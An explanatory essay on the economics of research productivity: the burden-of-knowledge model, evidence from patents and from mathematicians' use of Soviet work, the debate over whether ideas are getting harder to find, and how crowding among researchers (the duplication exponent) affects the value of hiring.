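The model divides technology into areas such as aircraft or drugs. Each area rests on a body of knowledge, which Jones pictures as a circle with depth D. An innovator chooses an area and learns a share b of its circle, or b × D in total. Training costs (b × D)^ε, where ε determines how steeply the cost rises as people learn more. Developing an idea takes knowledge of the whole circle, so a team needs at least 1/b members, rounded up.

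Suppose each person covers a quarter of the circle, so four people can cover all of it. If the depth doubles and everyone learns 50% more than before, each person knows a smaller share of the field despite the extra training. Each now covers only three sixteenths of the circle, so a team needs at least six people to cover all of it.

Broader knowledge brings an innovator more ideas, in proportion to b^β, but it also costs more to acquire. Under these assumptions, innovators always choose to spend the same proportion of their lifetime income on training, so they train more as incomes rise. Their expertise still narrows if the depth of knowledge grows faster than the amount they learn, which happens when δ, the growth rate of depth divided by the growth rate of productivity, is greater than 1/ε.

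More surprisingly, the model predicts that people will train equally long in different fields, even if there is more to learn in one than another. This is because people can choose their field. If aircraft take more learning than toys, fewer people will go into aircraft, and those who do will face less competition for ideas. People keep moving until incomes are equal, and because training stays in proportion to income, training is equal too. The aircraft engineers therefore know a smaller share of their field and work in larger teams.

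Jones therefore makes six predictions. Training, specialisation and team size should all rise over time. At any given time, people in deeper fields should be more specialised and work in larger teams, but have no more training than people in shallower fields.

In the model, working in a team takes no extra time or effort, so larger teams do not in themselves make people less productive. People have fewer ideas only because each of them knows a smaller share of the field. Any time lost to coordination would reduce their productivity further.

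### What the conclusion about growth depends on

In the long run, the model's growth rate of productivity is:

g = (1 − σ) × n / [1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)]

Here n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and σ measures how much people in the same specialty duplicate each other's work. χ is positive if existing technology makes new ideas easier to find and negative if the best ideas are running out.

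In an invented example, let n = 2%, σ = 0.25, χ = 0 and ε = 1. If δ = 1, people keep up with the frontier without narrowing their expertise, and productivity grows by 1.5% a year. If δ = 2 and β = 0.5, growth falls to 1%. Raising χ to 0.5 brings it back to 1.5%, because existing technology then helps researchers enough to offset the burden. How much the burden of knowledge slows growth therefore depends on parameters that Jones does not estimate. In all three cases, long-run growth falls to zero if the number of researchers stops growing.

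Jones points out that the burden of knowledge enters this formula in the same way as ideas running out, so figures on falling research productivity can't show which of the two is responsible. The evidence has to come from what researchers do.

### Patents and the ages of inventors

Jones tested the predictions on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he searched a public website for 224,152 inventors whose postcodes were on record and found birth dates for about 56,000 of them.

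He measured specialisation by how often inventors working alone switched to a different technological field between consecutive patents. To measure depth, he built a citation tree for each patent, made up of the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. The table shows his results, with depth in standard deviations of the tree's logged size.

| Measure | Change over time | Difference when the tree is one standard deviation larger |
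|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 | About 0.15 more than for an average tree |
| Chance of switching field (average 54%) | Fell by about 6% per decade, or 3 percentage points | 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower |
| Age at first patent | Rose by 0.66 years per decade | At most 0.1 years higher |

The growth in team size is the most secure of these results, since it appears in all 36 technological categories. But the rate varies a lot with who owned the patent. Teams grew by about 0.39 inventors per decade in US organisations outside government, but by only 0.05 where the inventors hadn't assigned the patent to anyone. If everyone had more to learn, independent inventors should also need more partners. They may need fewer because they choose simpler problems, but organisations may also have formed larger teams for reasons unrelated to how much there is to learn.

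The age result is weaker than a sample of 56,000 birth dates would suggest. The data don't name inventors before 1975, so Jones couldn't tell whether an older person's first recorded patent was really their first. He therefore used only the 6,541 people who first appeared after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time. Their average age at first patent rose by about one year over the whole period. Some of that rise may reflect the falling birth rate of the 1960s, which left fewer Americans at the young end of this age range by the late 1990s. The sample also leaves out people who always worked under contract to a company, because the postcodes came only from patents that the inventors had not yet assigned.

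Age at first patent hardly differs between fields, averaging about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology. This fits the model, but it could also be because schools and universities run courses of similar length in every subject. The comparison also includes only people in a ten-year age range, which makes large differences between fields less likely.

The match with all six predictions is weaker evidence than six successful forecasts would be, because a reader can't tell how far the facts shaped the model. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005), the working paper, derives the predictions from the model and then tests them, while the later version presents the six facts first and builds the model to explain them.

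### Later starts among Nobel laureates and great inventors

*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) finds that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their noted work also rose, by about six years over the twentieth century.

An older population could produce the same trend. If there are more 50-year-olds and fewer 30-year-olds, more great work will come from 50-year-olds even if people are as productive at each age as before. Jones used a statistical model to separate this effect from a change in productivity at each age, and found considerable support for such a change. Great innovators began to produce major ideas eight years later in life at the end of the century than at the beginning, and they didn't make up for the late start by being more productive after early middle age.

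Longer education plausibly explains much of the delay. In Jones's data on laureates alone, the age at the prize-winning work rose by 5.8 years per century and the age at the highest degree rose by 4.1. Later degrees could therefore account for about 70% of the shift, although this comparison doesn't show why the degrees came later.

A late start may also reduce output less among ordinary researchers than among laureates. Dubois, Rochet and Schlenker (2013), in *Productivity and mobility in academic research*, examined mathematicians' publications from 1984 to 2006 and found that productivity declined only weakly with age. Mathematicians who start late could therefore recover some of the lost output by working to a later age.

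### What mathematicians did with Soviet knowledge

Mathematics is a good field for testing the burden of knowledge because few mathematicians need expensive equipment. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. Over that period, the average age at which researchers first published in one of these journals rose, and so did the number of coauthors. Solo papers also cited more references over time, which can't be due to extra coauthors adding to the list.

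These trends fit the theory but don't establish it. Reference lists have grown across science, and a mathematician might publish in a top journal later because more people are competing for space in it.

The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a better test. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel and foreign publication, so much of their work was unknown in the West until about 1990. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a colleague from the Soviet Union told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

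Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) reasoned in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* that the new knowledge should have changed some subfields more than others. They compared the three subfields where Soviet mathematicians had contributed most, including partial differential equations, with the three where they had contributed least. They excluded every paper with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians couldn't produce the result. This left about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010.

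| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Soviet contribution | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Smallest Soviet contribution | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew about 8% more in the subfields that gained most from Soviet work (1.33 / 1.23 = 1.08). The regression, which adjusts for year and subfield, gives almost the same figure, equivalent to roughly one additional author for every eight papers.

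The timing also fits, since the gap between the two groups was stable before 1990 and then began to widen, although it took about eight years to become statistically significant. Authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialised. The number of topics they had published on in the previous five years fell by about 7% relative to the other group. The fall was 6% among mathematicians at the start of their careers, but only 1% when Agrawal and colleagues followed the same people over time. We would expect this if people mostly choose how many topics to work on when they train and seldom change that later.

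The size of the effect depends on the comparison. It drops to between 4% and 5% when the top three, five or ten subfields are compared with all the others, and it is not statistically significant when the regression uses each subfield's rank. The main comparison includes only six subfields, so an unrelated change in one of them could affect the result more than the large number of papers suggests.

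Competition for jobs is the most serious alternative explanation. Borjas and Doran found that after many Soviet mathematicians emigrated, American mathematicians whose research overlapped with theirs became less productive and more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing. People under such pressure might write more joint papers to spread their risk.

To check this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. Teams in the Soviet-rich subfields grew about 7% more there as well. The check is imperfect because a Japanese journal can publish authors from anywhere. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), also reports that the effect appears outside the United States and is unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived in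 a country. Together, these results make it unlikely that job competition explains the whole effect.

The estimate of about a quarter is rough. It comes from dividing the extra 8% by the total growth of 33% in the Soviet-rich subfields, which assumes that accumulating knowledge had no effect in the other subfields. If it did, the estimate is too low. But researchers may absorb knowledge more easily when it arrives gradually than all at once, which would make the estimate too high. The burden of knowledge probably explains a smaller share in fields that depend on costly equipment.

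The study also doesn't show that newcomers trained for longer. The Soviet results gave mathematicians new opportunities as well as more to learn, as they did for Diaconis. New methods might have given them more reasons to work together even if nobody needed more training.

### Other reasons for larger teams and later starts

Cheaper communication must have helped teams to grow. It may also have encouraged specialisation by making it easier for specialists to find partners. But it doesn't explain why people make their first inventions later. Studies of a few fields also suggest that coauthorship was already rising early in the twentieth century, long before email. And there is no obvious reason why communication should have improved more in the Soviet-rich subfields after 1990.

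The rules for academic credit could lengthen author lists without much change in the research. People who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements may now appear as coauthors. Researchers can also list more papers by writing them together. If two economists who each write two solo papers a year write all four together instead, each can list four for about the same amount of work and depends less on the success of any one paper. These incentives probably explain some of the growth in author lists, especially where promotion depends on the number of publications, but they don't explain longer training.

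Doctorates might have become longer for reasons other than there being more to learn. They lengthened in all major fields between 1967 and 1986, and postdoctoral jobs became more common in the life sciences. Some students may stay longer because there are too few permanent jobs, or because their supervisors benefit from experienced, inexpensive staff. The blog Nintil notes that scientists now get their first grants later and discusses whether funders are biased against the young.

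Patent data help a little, because the age at first patent rose among inventors at companies as well as at institutions that rely on grants. But many of the inventors at companies also have doctorates, so a shortage of academic jobs could still have delayed them.

Nintil quotes a study in which the ageing of the workforce as a whole explained only 13% of the rise in scientists' average age. Longer training may explain some of the rest, but the average would have risen even if newcomers had nothing more to learn. Scientists in 1993 were 4.9 years younger on average than they would eventually be if people kept entering and leaving the profession at the same rates.

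A rise in authors' ages doesn't necessarily mean that newcomers have more to learn. In economics, the share of authors in three top journals who were 35 or younger fell from 50.5% in 1963 to 33.0% in 2011, according to figures in VoxEU, a site where economists discuss research and policy. Over the same period, the share over 50 rose from 4.2% to 18.9%, while the share aged 36 to 50 hardly changed. Most of the shift was towards people who had finished training decades earlier, which is easier to explain by longer publishing careers than by longer training.

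Jones's best argument is that none of the rival explanations accounts for longer training, narrower expertise and larger teams by itself. If people were studying for longer without having more to learn, their expertise should be getting broader. But several causes could be acting at once, with a shortage of jobs lengthening training, credit rules lengthening author lists and cheaper communication encouraging people to specialise. The Soviet study is valuable because it tests one of these causes separately.

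### Do new theories reduce the amount to learn?

Critics object that knowledge doesn't simply accumulate, because a better theory can make much of the old material unnecessary. Medieval astronomers spent years mastering the circles moving on circles that described the planets' paths around the Earth, and Kepler replaced them with ellipses around the Sun. Tools can also reduce what people need to learn. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer doesn't need to know how to make a chip.

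Jones accepts part of this objection. He writes that better teaching, or a scientific revolution that simplifies a field, could reduce the burden. In his model, either would make the frontier easier to reach. The disagreement is therefore about whether knowledge has been accumulating faster than people have been simplifying it.

A new theory reduces what newcomers must learn only to a limited extent. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics because it works well for most purposes, although Einstein's theory is more accurate. The person who develops a new theory usually has to master the old one too, if only to show what is wrong with it, so mainly later generations have less to learn.

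The citation trees can't settle the question, because citing one recent patent adds its whole tree to the depth, including patents that nobody has needed to read for decades. The trends in specialisation are better evidence. If simplification had kept pace, longer training should have made inventors broader, but solo inventors became less likely to switch fields. In mathematics, the gap in team size was still widening in 2010, twenty years after the Soviet results became available, even though textbook writers had had plenty of time to simplify the new material. This suggests that simplification is slow, but a more fundamental change in a field could reverse the trend.

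### Young fields and the time spent teaching

In a field with little to learn, the model predicts researchers with broad expertise and small teams, but not shorter training. People would move into the field because it was easier to learn, until duplicated work made it no more attractive than other fields.

In the model, a field's depth is the knowledge its problems require, wherever that knowledge comes from, so a young field can still be deep. Biotechnology was young when Jones's patent data were collected, yet its patents averaged 2.75 inventors, compared with about 2 for patents in general. AI safety research has little settled knowledge of its own, but many of its problems require statistics, programming and experience with large models. For those problems, the prediction of small teams of generalists may not hold.

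The model says nothing about teachers' time, because it treats training as a cost that only the newcomer pays. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter:

share of experienced people's time spent teaching = newcomers per experienced person each year × years of teaching time each newcomer needs

If each newcomer needs three months of an experienced person's time, teaching takes up 2.5% of experienced people's time in a field that grows by 10% a year, and 25% in a field that doubles in a year. If newcomers need six months because there is more to learn, the share in the doubling field rises to 50%. A growing burden of knowledge therefore takes the most time from experienced people when the field is also expanding quickly.

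It isn't obvious whether newcomers to a young field need more teaching or less. There is less to know, but less of it is in textbooks, so they may have to learn more from colleagues. The history of Soviet mathematics suggests that good teachers can influence a field for generations. Agrawal and colleagues describe how Nikolai Luzin trained several generations of leading mathematicians in Moscow, while fields such as algebraic geometry had few outstanding mentors. Students had little access to foreign journals or travel, so they had good reason to choose a subfield where somebody could teach them.

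## Does each researcher achieve less than before?

In most of the fields economists have measured, each researcher now adds less to the growth rate than a researcher did fifty years ago. It is much less certain that each researcher has fewer ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence, covering computer chips, crops, medicine, companies and the US economy. The burden of knowledge is one possible reason for the decline.

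### Growth, researchers and wages

Bloom and colleagues start from an equation that is true by definition:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

If a technology keeps improving by 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. Growth here is a percentage, so an improvement from 100 to 102 counts the same as one from 1,000 to 1,020, although the second gain is ten times larger in absolute terms. Much of the dispute is about whether percentage growth is the right measure.

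Companies usually report what they spend on research, not how many researchers that pays for. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. Suppose a company spent $10 million on research when these men earned $50,000 on average, and later spent $40 million when they earned $100,000. Its spending quadrupled, but its effective researchers only doubled, from 200 to 400. Without this adjustment, research would appear less productive just because pay had risen.

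Dividing research spending by a wage also puts equipment and people in the same unit. If the wage is $100,000, a $100,000 microscope counts as one researcher. This method gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less.

### Eighteen times as many researchers for the same doubling

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law. This is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. The number of effective researchers increased 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

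The estimated fall in productivity depends on which research is counted. Only 8% of Intel's patents in 2010, for example, were for semiconductors. When Bloom and colleagues counted each firm's research spending in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, the estimated increase in researchers was 8-fold instead of 18-fold. Productivity still fell by 4.8% a year.

Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but this mostly reflects how fast the company grew, since it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Leaving older firms such as Fairchild out of the data could therefore greatly distort the result.

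### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

Some economists had argued that research productivity might be constant within each product, with a growing number of researchers spread over a growing number of products. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at single products as well as the whole economy. The table gives results from their working paper. Ranges show the results of counting research narrowly and broadly.

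| Case | Period | Increase in research effort | Research productivity, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | −4.4% to −7.3% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | −3.3% to −6.1% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7- to 11-fold | +1.3% to −3.4% |
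| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% |
| Cancer deaths | 1975–2006 | 3.5- to 14-fold | −0.6% to −5.1% |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | −3.7% to −7.2% |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% |

For crops, the researchers divided growth in yield per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather, by the amount of research aimed at raising yields. Yields grew by about 1.5% a year. The narrow count includes only research on the seeds themselves, while the broad one adds research on pesticides and other crop protection. Research productivity generally declined, but for cotton it rose under the broad count.

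The medical results are less convincing because Bloom and colleagues measured productivity as the years of life saved divided by the number of papers or clinical trials on a disease. For cancer trials, this ratio fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to little more than one in 2006. If researchers now publish the same amount of work in more papers, productivity will appear to fall even though nobody is achieving less. Productivity in cancer research also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

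Bloom and colleagues compared research spending with growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker at US listed firms since 1980. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, though it rose at 22% of the 1,712 firms they could follow for two decades. This company-level evidence is probably their weakest, because young companies' sales growth tends to slow as they get bigger, whether or not their researchers are running out of ideas.

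For the economy, they measured the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Growth slowed by less than a factor of two, and the rest of the fall comes from a 23-fold increase in research effort. At this rate, research productivity halves every 13 years. Nintil mentions a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that used the same method and found a decline outside the United States too.

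### What φ means

Economists describe the link between research and technology with an idea production function:

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it improves per year, S is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The duplication exponent, λ, describes how output responds to the number of people working at the same time, and in this section it equals 1. The other exponent, φ, describes how the existing level of technology affects the search for new ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

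growth rate = θ × S^λ × A^(φ − 1)

If φ is 1, A disappears from the right-hand side, and a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. If φ is below 1, the growth rate they produce falls as technology advances. Suppose technology is at level 100 and improves by 2 units a year. The table shows what the same number of researchers would achieve at level 200.

| φ | Improvement per year | Growth rate |
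|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 units | 2% |
| 0.8 | 3.5 units | 1.7% |
| 0 | 2 units | 1% |
| −2.4 | 0.4 units | 0.2% |

When φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher makes larger improvements than before, but not large enough to keep the growth rate constant. Each researcher's improvements get smaller only if φ is negative. People who say ideas are getting harder to find may mean either that φ is below 1 or that it is below 0.

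Paul Romer set φ to 1 in the 1990 model that later earned him a Nobel Prize. According to *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on the history of these models, he chose this value partly because it made the mathematics convenient. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of US scientists and engineers in research had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987 without anything like a fivefold increase in growth. (He is a coauthor of the 2020 study, and a different person from Benjamin Jones, who developed the burden of knowledge.)

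Bloom and colleagues' results imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the US economy. They calculate 1 − φ by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips, that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

A fast annual decline in research productivity doesn't necessarily mean that a field is close to exhausted. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet chips have the φ closest to 1. Each doubling of chip density requires only about 15% more researchers (2^0.2) to keep growth steady, whereas each doubling of TFP requires more than ten times as many (2^3.4). Productivity in chip research fell quickly because chip density doubled more than twenty times in 43 years.

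### Is percentage growth the right yardstick?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that research productivity can fall or rise depending on whether growth is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. In their invented example, wheat yields start at 100 bushels an acre and the number of researchers stays constant. Growth slows from 3% to 2% a year over four decades, so productivity measured in percentages falls by a third. But yields are much higher by then, so the annual gain rises from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4, and productivity measured in bushels rises by 80%.

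For chips, the number of transistors added per year was over a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher therefore added about 64,000 times as many transistors. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, also questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark.

Bloom and colleagues concede part of this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Guzey and colleagues also point out that the paper is inconsistent. It measures medical progress in years of life because life expectancy rises in a straight line, but it measures crop yields in percentages even though yields also rise in a straight line.

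In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit. They chose to measure progress in percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century. They add that if even straight-line progress needs exponentially more research, exponential progress must be even harder.

The reply is right about growth, but it doesn't justify saying that chip researchers have fewer or smaller ideas. In most of the other cases, though, the choice of measure matters less than Guzey and colleagues suggest. Switching from percentage to absolute improvements reverses the result for chips, but not for corn, soybeans, wheat or the US economy. If corn yields rise by the same number of bushels every year while research effort grows at least fivefold, each researcher adds fewer bushels as well as a smaller percentage. The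 same is true of the economy, since Guzey and colleagues find that TFP has grown linearly since 1950.

### Did the study choose the right cases?

Progress in established products such as corn and computer chips may well get harder while new fields open up. Guzey and colleagues note that a similar study 100 or 200 years ago would have looked at mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and missed the transistor. Nicholas Bloom agrees that individual areas obviously slow down, but he told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that the question is whether enough new fields appear to offset this.

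Only data on the whole economy can answer that, and total factor productivity (TFP) is a poor measure of innovation over short periods. TFP fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. In Italy, TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. TFP also misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia, and it can fall because of a recession or bad management.

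These are good reasons not to trust the exact figure of 41. But for research productivity to have stayed constant since the 1930s, true growth in the 2000s would have to be 41 times the measured rate. Even if true growth were twice the official rate, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of about 20.

### Who counts as a researcher, and how good are they?

Guzey and colleagues also try to show how easily the 18-fold increase in chip researchers could disappear. They first reduce it to 8-fold by excluding research unrelated to semiconductors, as Bloom and colleagues had done. Then they assume that half of the remaining research was for other uses, such as solar cells, which leaves a 4-fold increase. Next they assume the average chip researcher has become only a quarter as productive because the most talented engineers went into software, which leaves no increase. Finally,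 they assume that ageing, bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to produce ideas and put them to use. On these assumptions, ideas for better chips have become twice as easy to find.

They call this a hypothetical exercise and say it is implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The first two steps correct a possible error in counting researchers, while the last two offer reasons why each researcher achieves less. If bureaucracy halves what engineers produce, their productivity really has fallen, even if ideas are as easy to find as before.

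The average ability of researchers may also fall as a field grows, because the best may join first. Bloom and colleagues argue that adjusting for wages already accounts for this, since a less able recruit earns less and so counts as less than one effective researcher. But that works only if pay is proportional to ability. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he cofounded Apple. That was only 22% more than the average male graduate earned. If pay differs much less than ability, the wage adjustment counts weaker recruits as nearly full researchers, and productivity appears to fall because the recruits are less able.

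Ekerdt and Wu (2024) modelled this process and showed that research productivity falls temporarily while more and more people move from production into research, according to Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. But talent alone seems unlikely to explain the whole decline in research productivity in chips, because the average researcher would have to be one eighteenth as productive as in 1971.

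### Are ideas scarcer, or do they lead to less growth?

A different objection, from Fort and colleagues, is that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them. If a company invents a better seed but farmers don't buy it, yields won't rise, and the research will look unproductive.

Fort and colleagues linked patents to census records of US firms and compared research spending with the patents that firms applied for between 1977 and 2016. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed companies alone, the figure ended slightly below where it began. Listed companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period, so studies that use only those companies miss a growing share of US patents.

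They also followed the same firms over time. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in a firm's accumulated research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents, compared with 4.6% more by the 2010s. This link may not be causal, because a promising discovery could lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more. They then checked whether patenting had declined across all firms for reasons unrelated to how much research the firms did. They found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis, but one of those two used the most direct measures, patents granted and research spending.

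More patents could mean smaller inventions, so Fort and colleagues counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay based on the 2025 version of the study, reports that breakthroughs per research dollar had tripled since 1977. In the 2026 version, however, breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell back, though they ended above their starting level. This suggests that new fields bring bursts of ideas that fade as the fields mature, which fits Bloom and colleagues' findings on individual products.

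The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Imagine ten researchers who add ten patents a year to a stock of 100, so the stock grows by 10%. When the stock reaches 200, the same ten researchers produce 15 patents a year. Each now produces 50% more patents, but the stock grows by only 7.5%. If we count technology in patents, this corresponds to a φ between 0 and 1, which means that ideas become easier to find as the stock grows, but constant percentage growth still requires more researchers.

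Fort and colleagues also tested whether patents still lead to growth. The relationship between growth in a firm's patent stock and growth in its sales per worker was fairly steady over four decades. But they measured the stock's growth in percentages, so a firm with more patents needs more new ones for the same predicted growth in sales per worker.

Growth from sources other than a firm's own patents was lower after 2002. The Asterisk essay attributes this to markets that no longer reward the best firms. If half of all workers are at a firm that produces 100 units per worker and half are at one that produces 50, the average is 75. If the better firm's share of workers drops to 40%, the average falls to 70, even though each firm is as productive as before. The essay cites research by Decker and colleagues, who found that individual firms' productivity kept growing at the old rate while less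 productive firms gained market share. Fort and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They conclude that research results now become obsolete faster and that technological rivalry has increased. If much of what one firm gains comes from making a rival's product obsolete, this could help explain why research pays off for individual firms without raising growth overall.

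Weak competition or slow adoption could explain part of the decline for the economy and for companies, but neither easily explains the decline for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on which firm sells the most.

### Why lower productivity doesn't mean hiring fewer people

Suppose a group of 20 researchers improves a technology by 10% a year, and research productivity then halves. The group now needs 40 researchers to keep improving it by 10% a year. If the group stays at 20, the annual improvement falls to 5%, and if it shrinks to 10 because each person achieves less, the improvement falls to 2.5%. Bloom and colleagues compare the need for more researchers to the Red Queen's need to keep running to stay in the same place in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

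The semiconductor industry kept expanding its research for four decades while research productivity fell, presumably because better chips were worth the cost. An employer has to decide whether the progress another researcher would add is worth more than that person's salary. Falling productivity makes each unit of progress more expensive, but it may still be worth paying for, especially if its value is rising.

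φ also affects what a larger staff achieves in the long run. If φ is below 1, a single expansion speeds up growth only for a time, because the faster progress makes further growth harder to sustain. But the technology stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been. With λ equal to 1, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^(1/(1 − φ)). Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, that is a factor of 32 for chips, which puts them about ten years ahead of schedule, but only about 1.23 for the economy as a whole.

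## How much does each additional researcher add?

An additional researcher usually adds less than the average researcher, but published estimates of how much less vary enormously. For an employer, the additional researcher's contribution matters more than the long decline in research productivity, because that decline combines two effects. Problems may get harder as a field advances, so that 20 people achieve less than 20 people did a generation ago. The field may also become more crowded, so that 40 people working at the same time achieve less than twice as much as 20, because they repeat each other's work or wait for the same equipment.

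Hiring fewer people doesn't make the problems any easier, but it does reduce crowding.

### The duplication exponent

Economists describe crowding with the duplication exponent, λ:

output per year = k × S^λ

S is the number of people working at the same time, and k stands for everything else, including how hard the problems are. The contribution of one more researcher is the slope of this curve:

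λ × k × S^(λ − 1) = λ × (output / S)

The next researcher therefore adds λ times the average researcher's output. If 100 people produce 100 useful results a year and λ is 0.75, the 101st person adds about 0.75 of a result a year. The table shows the effect of quadrupling headcount when output per researcher starts at 1.

| λ | Total output | Output per researcher | What one more researcher would add | Growth in headcount needed to double output |
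|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much | 1 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.8 times as much | 0.71 | 0.53 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4-fold |

Total output rises in every row, so a λ below 1 is not in itself a reason to stop hiring. But a manager who divides last year's output by headcount will overestimate what the next person will add. After the expansion in the middle row, average output per person is 0.71 and the next person adds 0.53.

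### How much of the fall in chip research is crowding?

The number of effective researchers working on computer chips rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole fall to harder problems because they assume that doubling the number of researchers at a given time doubles their output (λ = 1).

With a λ of 0.75 instead, 18 times as many researchers would have raised the growth rate by a factor of 18^0.75, or about 9, if problems had stayed equally hard. The growth rate didn't rise, so problems must have become about 9 times harder. Crowding accounts for the remaining factor of 18^0.25, or about 2. With a λ of 0.5, harder problems and crowding would each account for a factor of about 4.

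Bloom and colleagues defend their choice of λ partly on the grounds that a lower value changes the size of the decline but not its direction. They describe halving the growth rate of research effort, which amounts to a λ of 0.5, as an extreme adjustment. They also argue that duplication and a shortage of talent may matter if an industry doubles its research in one year, but less if it expands gradually. They add that economists have no agreed value for λ. The economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, because researchers might benefit from exchanging ideas with more colleagues.

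They are right that there is a decline, but anyone deciding whether to hire also needs to know its size and cause, which depend heavily on λ.

### Why the estimates of λ disagree

Long-run trends can't reveal λ on their own. If the number of researchers and the technology both grow at steady rates, the model in the previous section gives:

growth of technology = λ × growth in the number of researchers / (1 − φ)

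*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up technological progress, uses a λ of 0.75 and a value of 2.4 for 1 − φ. With these values, technology grows by 1.25% a year if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. The same history also fits no crowding with very fast-rising difficulty (λ = 1, 1 − φ = 3.2), or severe crowding with slower-rising difficulty (λ = 0.5, 1 − φ = 1.6).

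To separate crowding from harder problems, economists usually compare countries, industries or firms and estimate how the amount of new knowledge depends on research resources and existing knowledge. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average λ of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research resources would produce 15% more new knowledge. At the same value, crowding in chip research would account for a factor of 10 and harder problems for a factor of less than 2.

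The average of 0.2 is probably too low to guide hiring. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to publish certain results. Estimates were higher when studies measured research effort by the number of workers, which is closer to what a lab wants to know, and lower when they used a country's population. Estimates were also higher in studies using instrumental variables, a method that looks only at changes in research effort with an outside cause. This helps when effort is badly measured or responds to success. Errors in measuring effort usually pull an estimate towards zero, so the higher values may well be closer to the truth.

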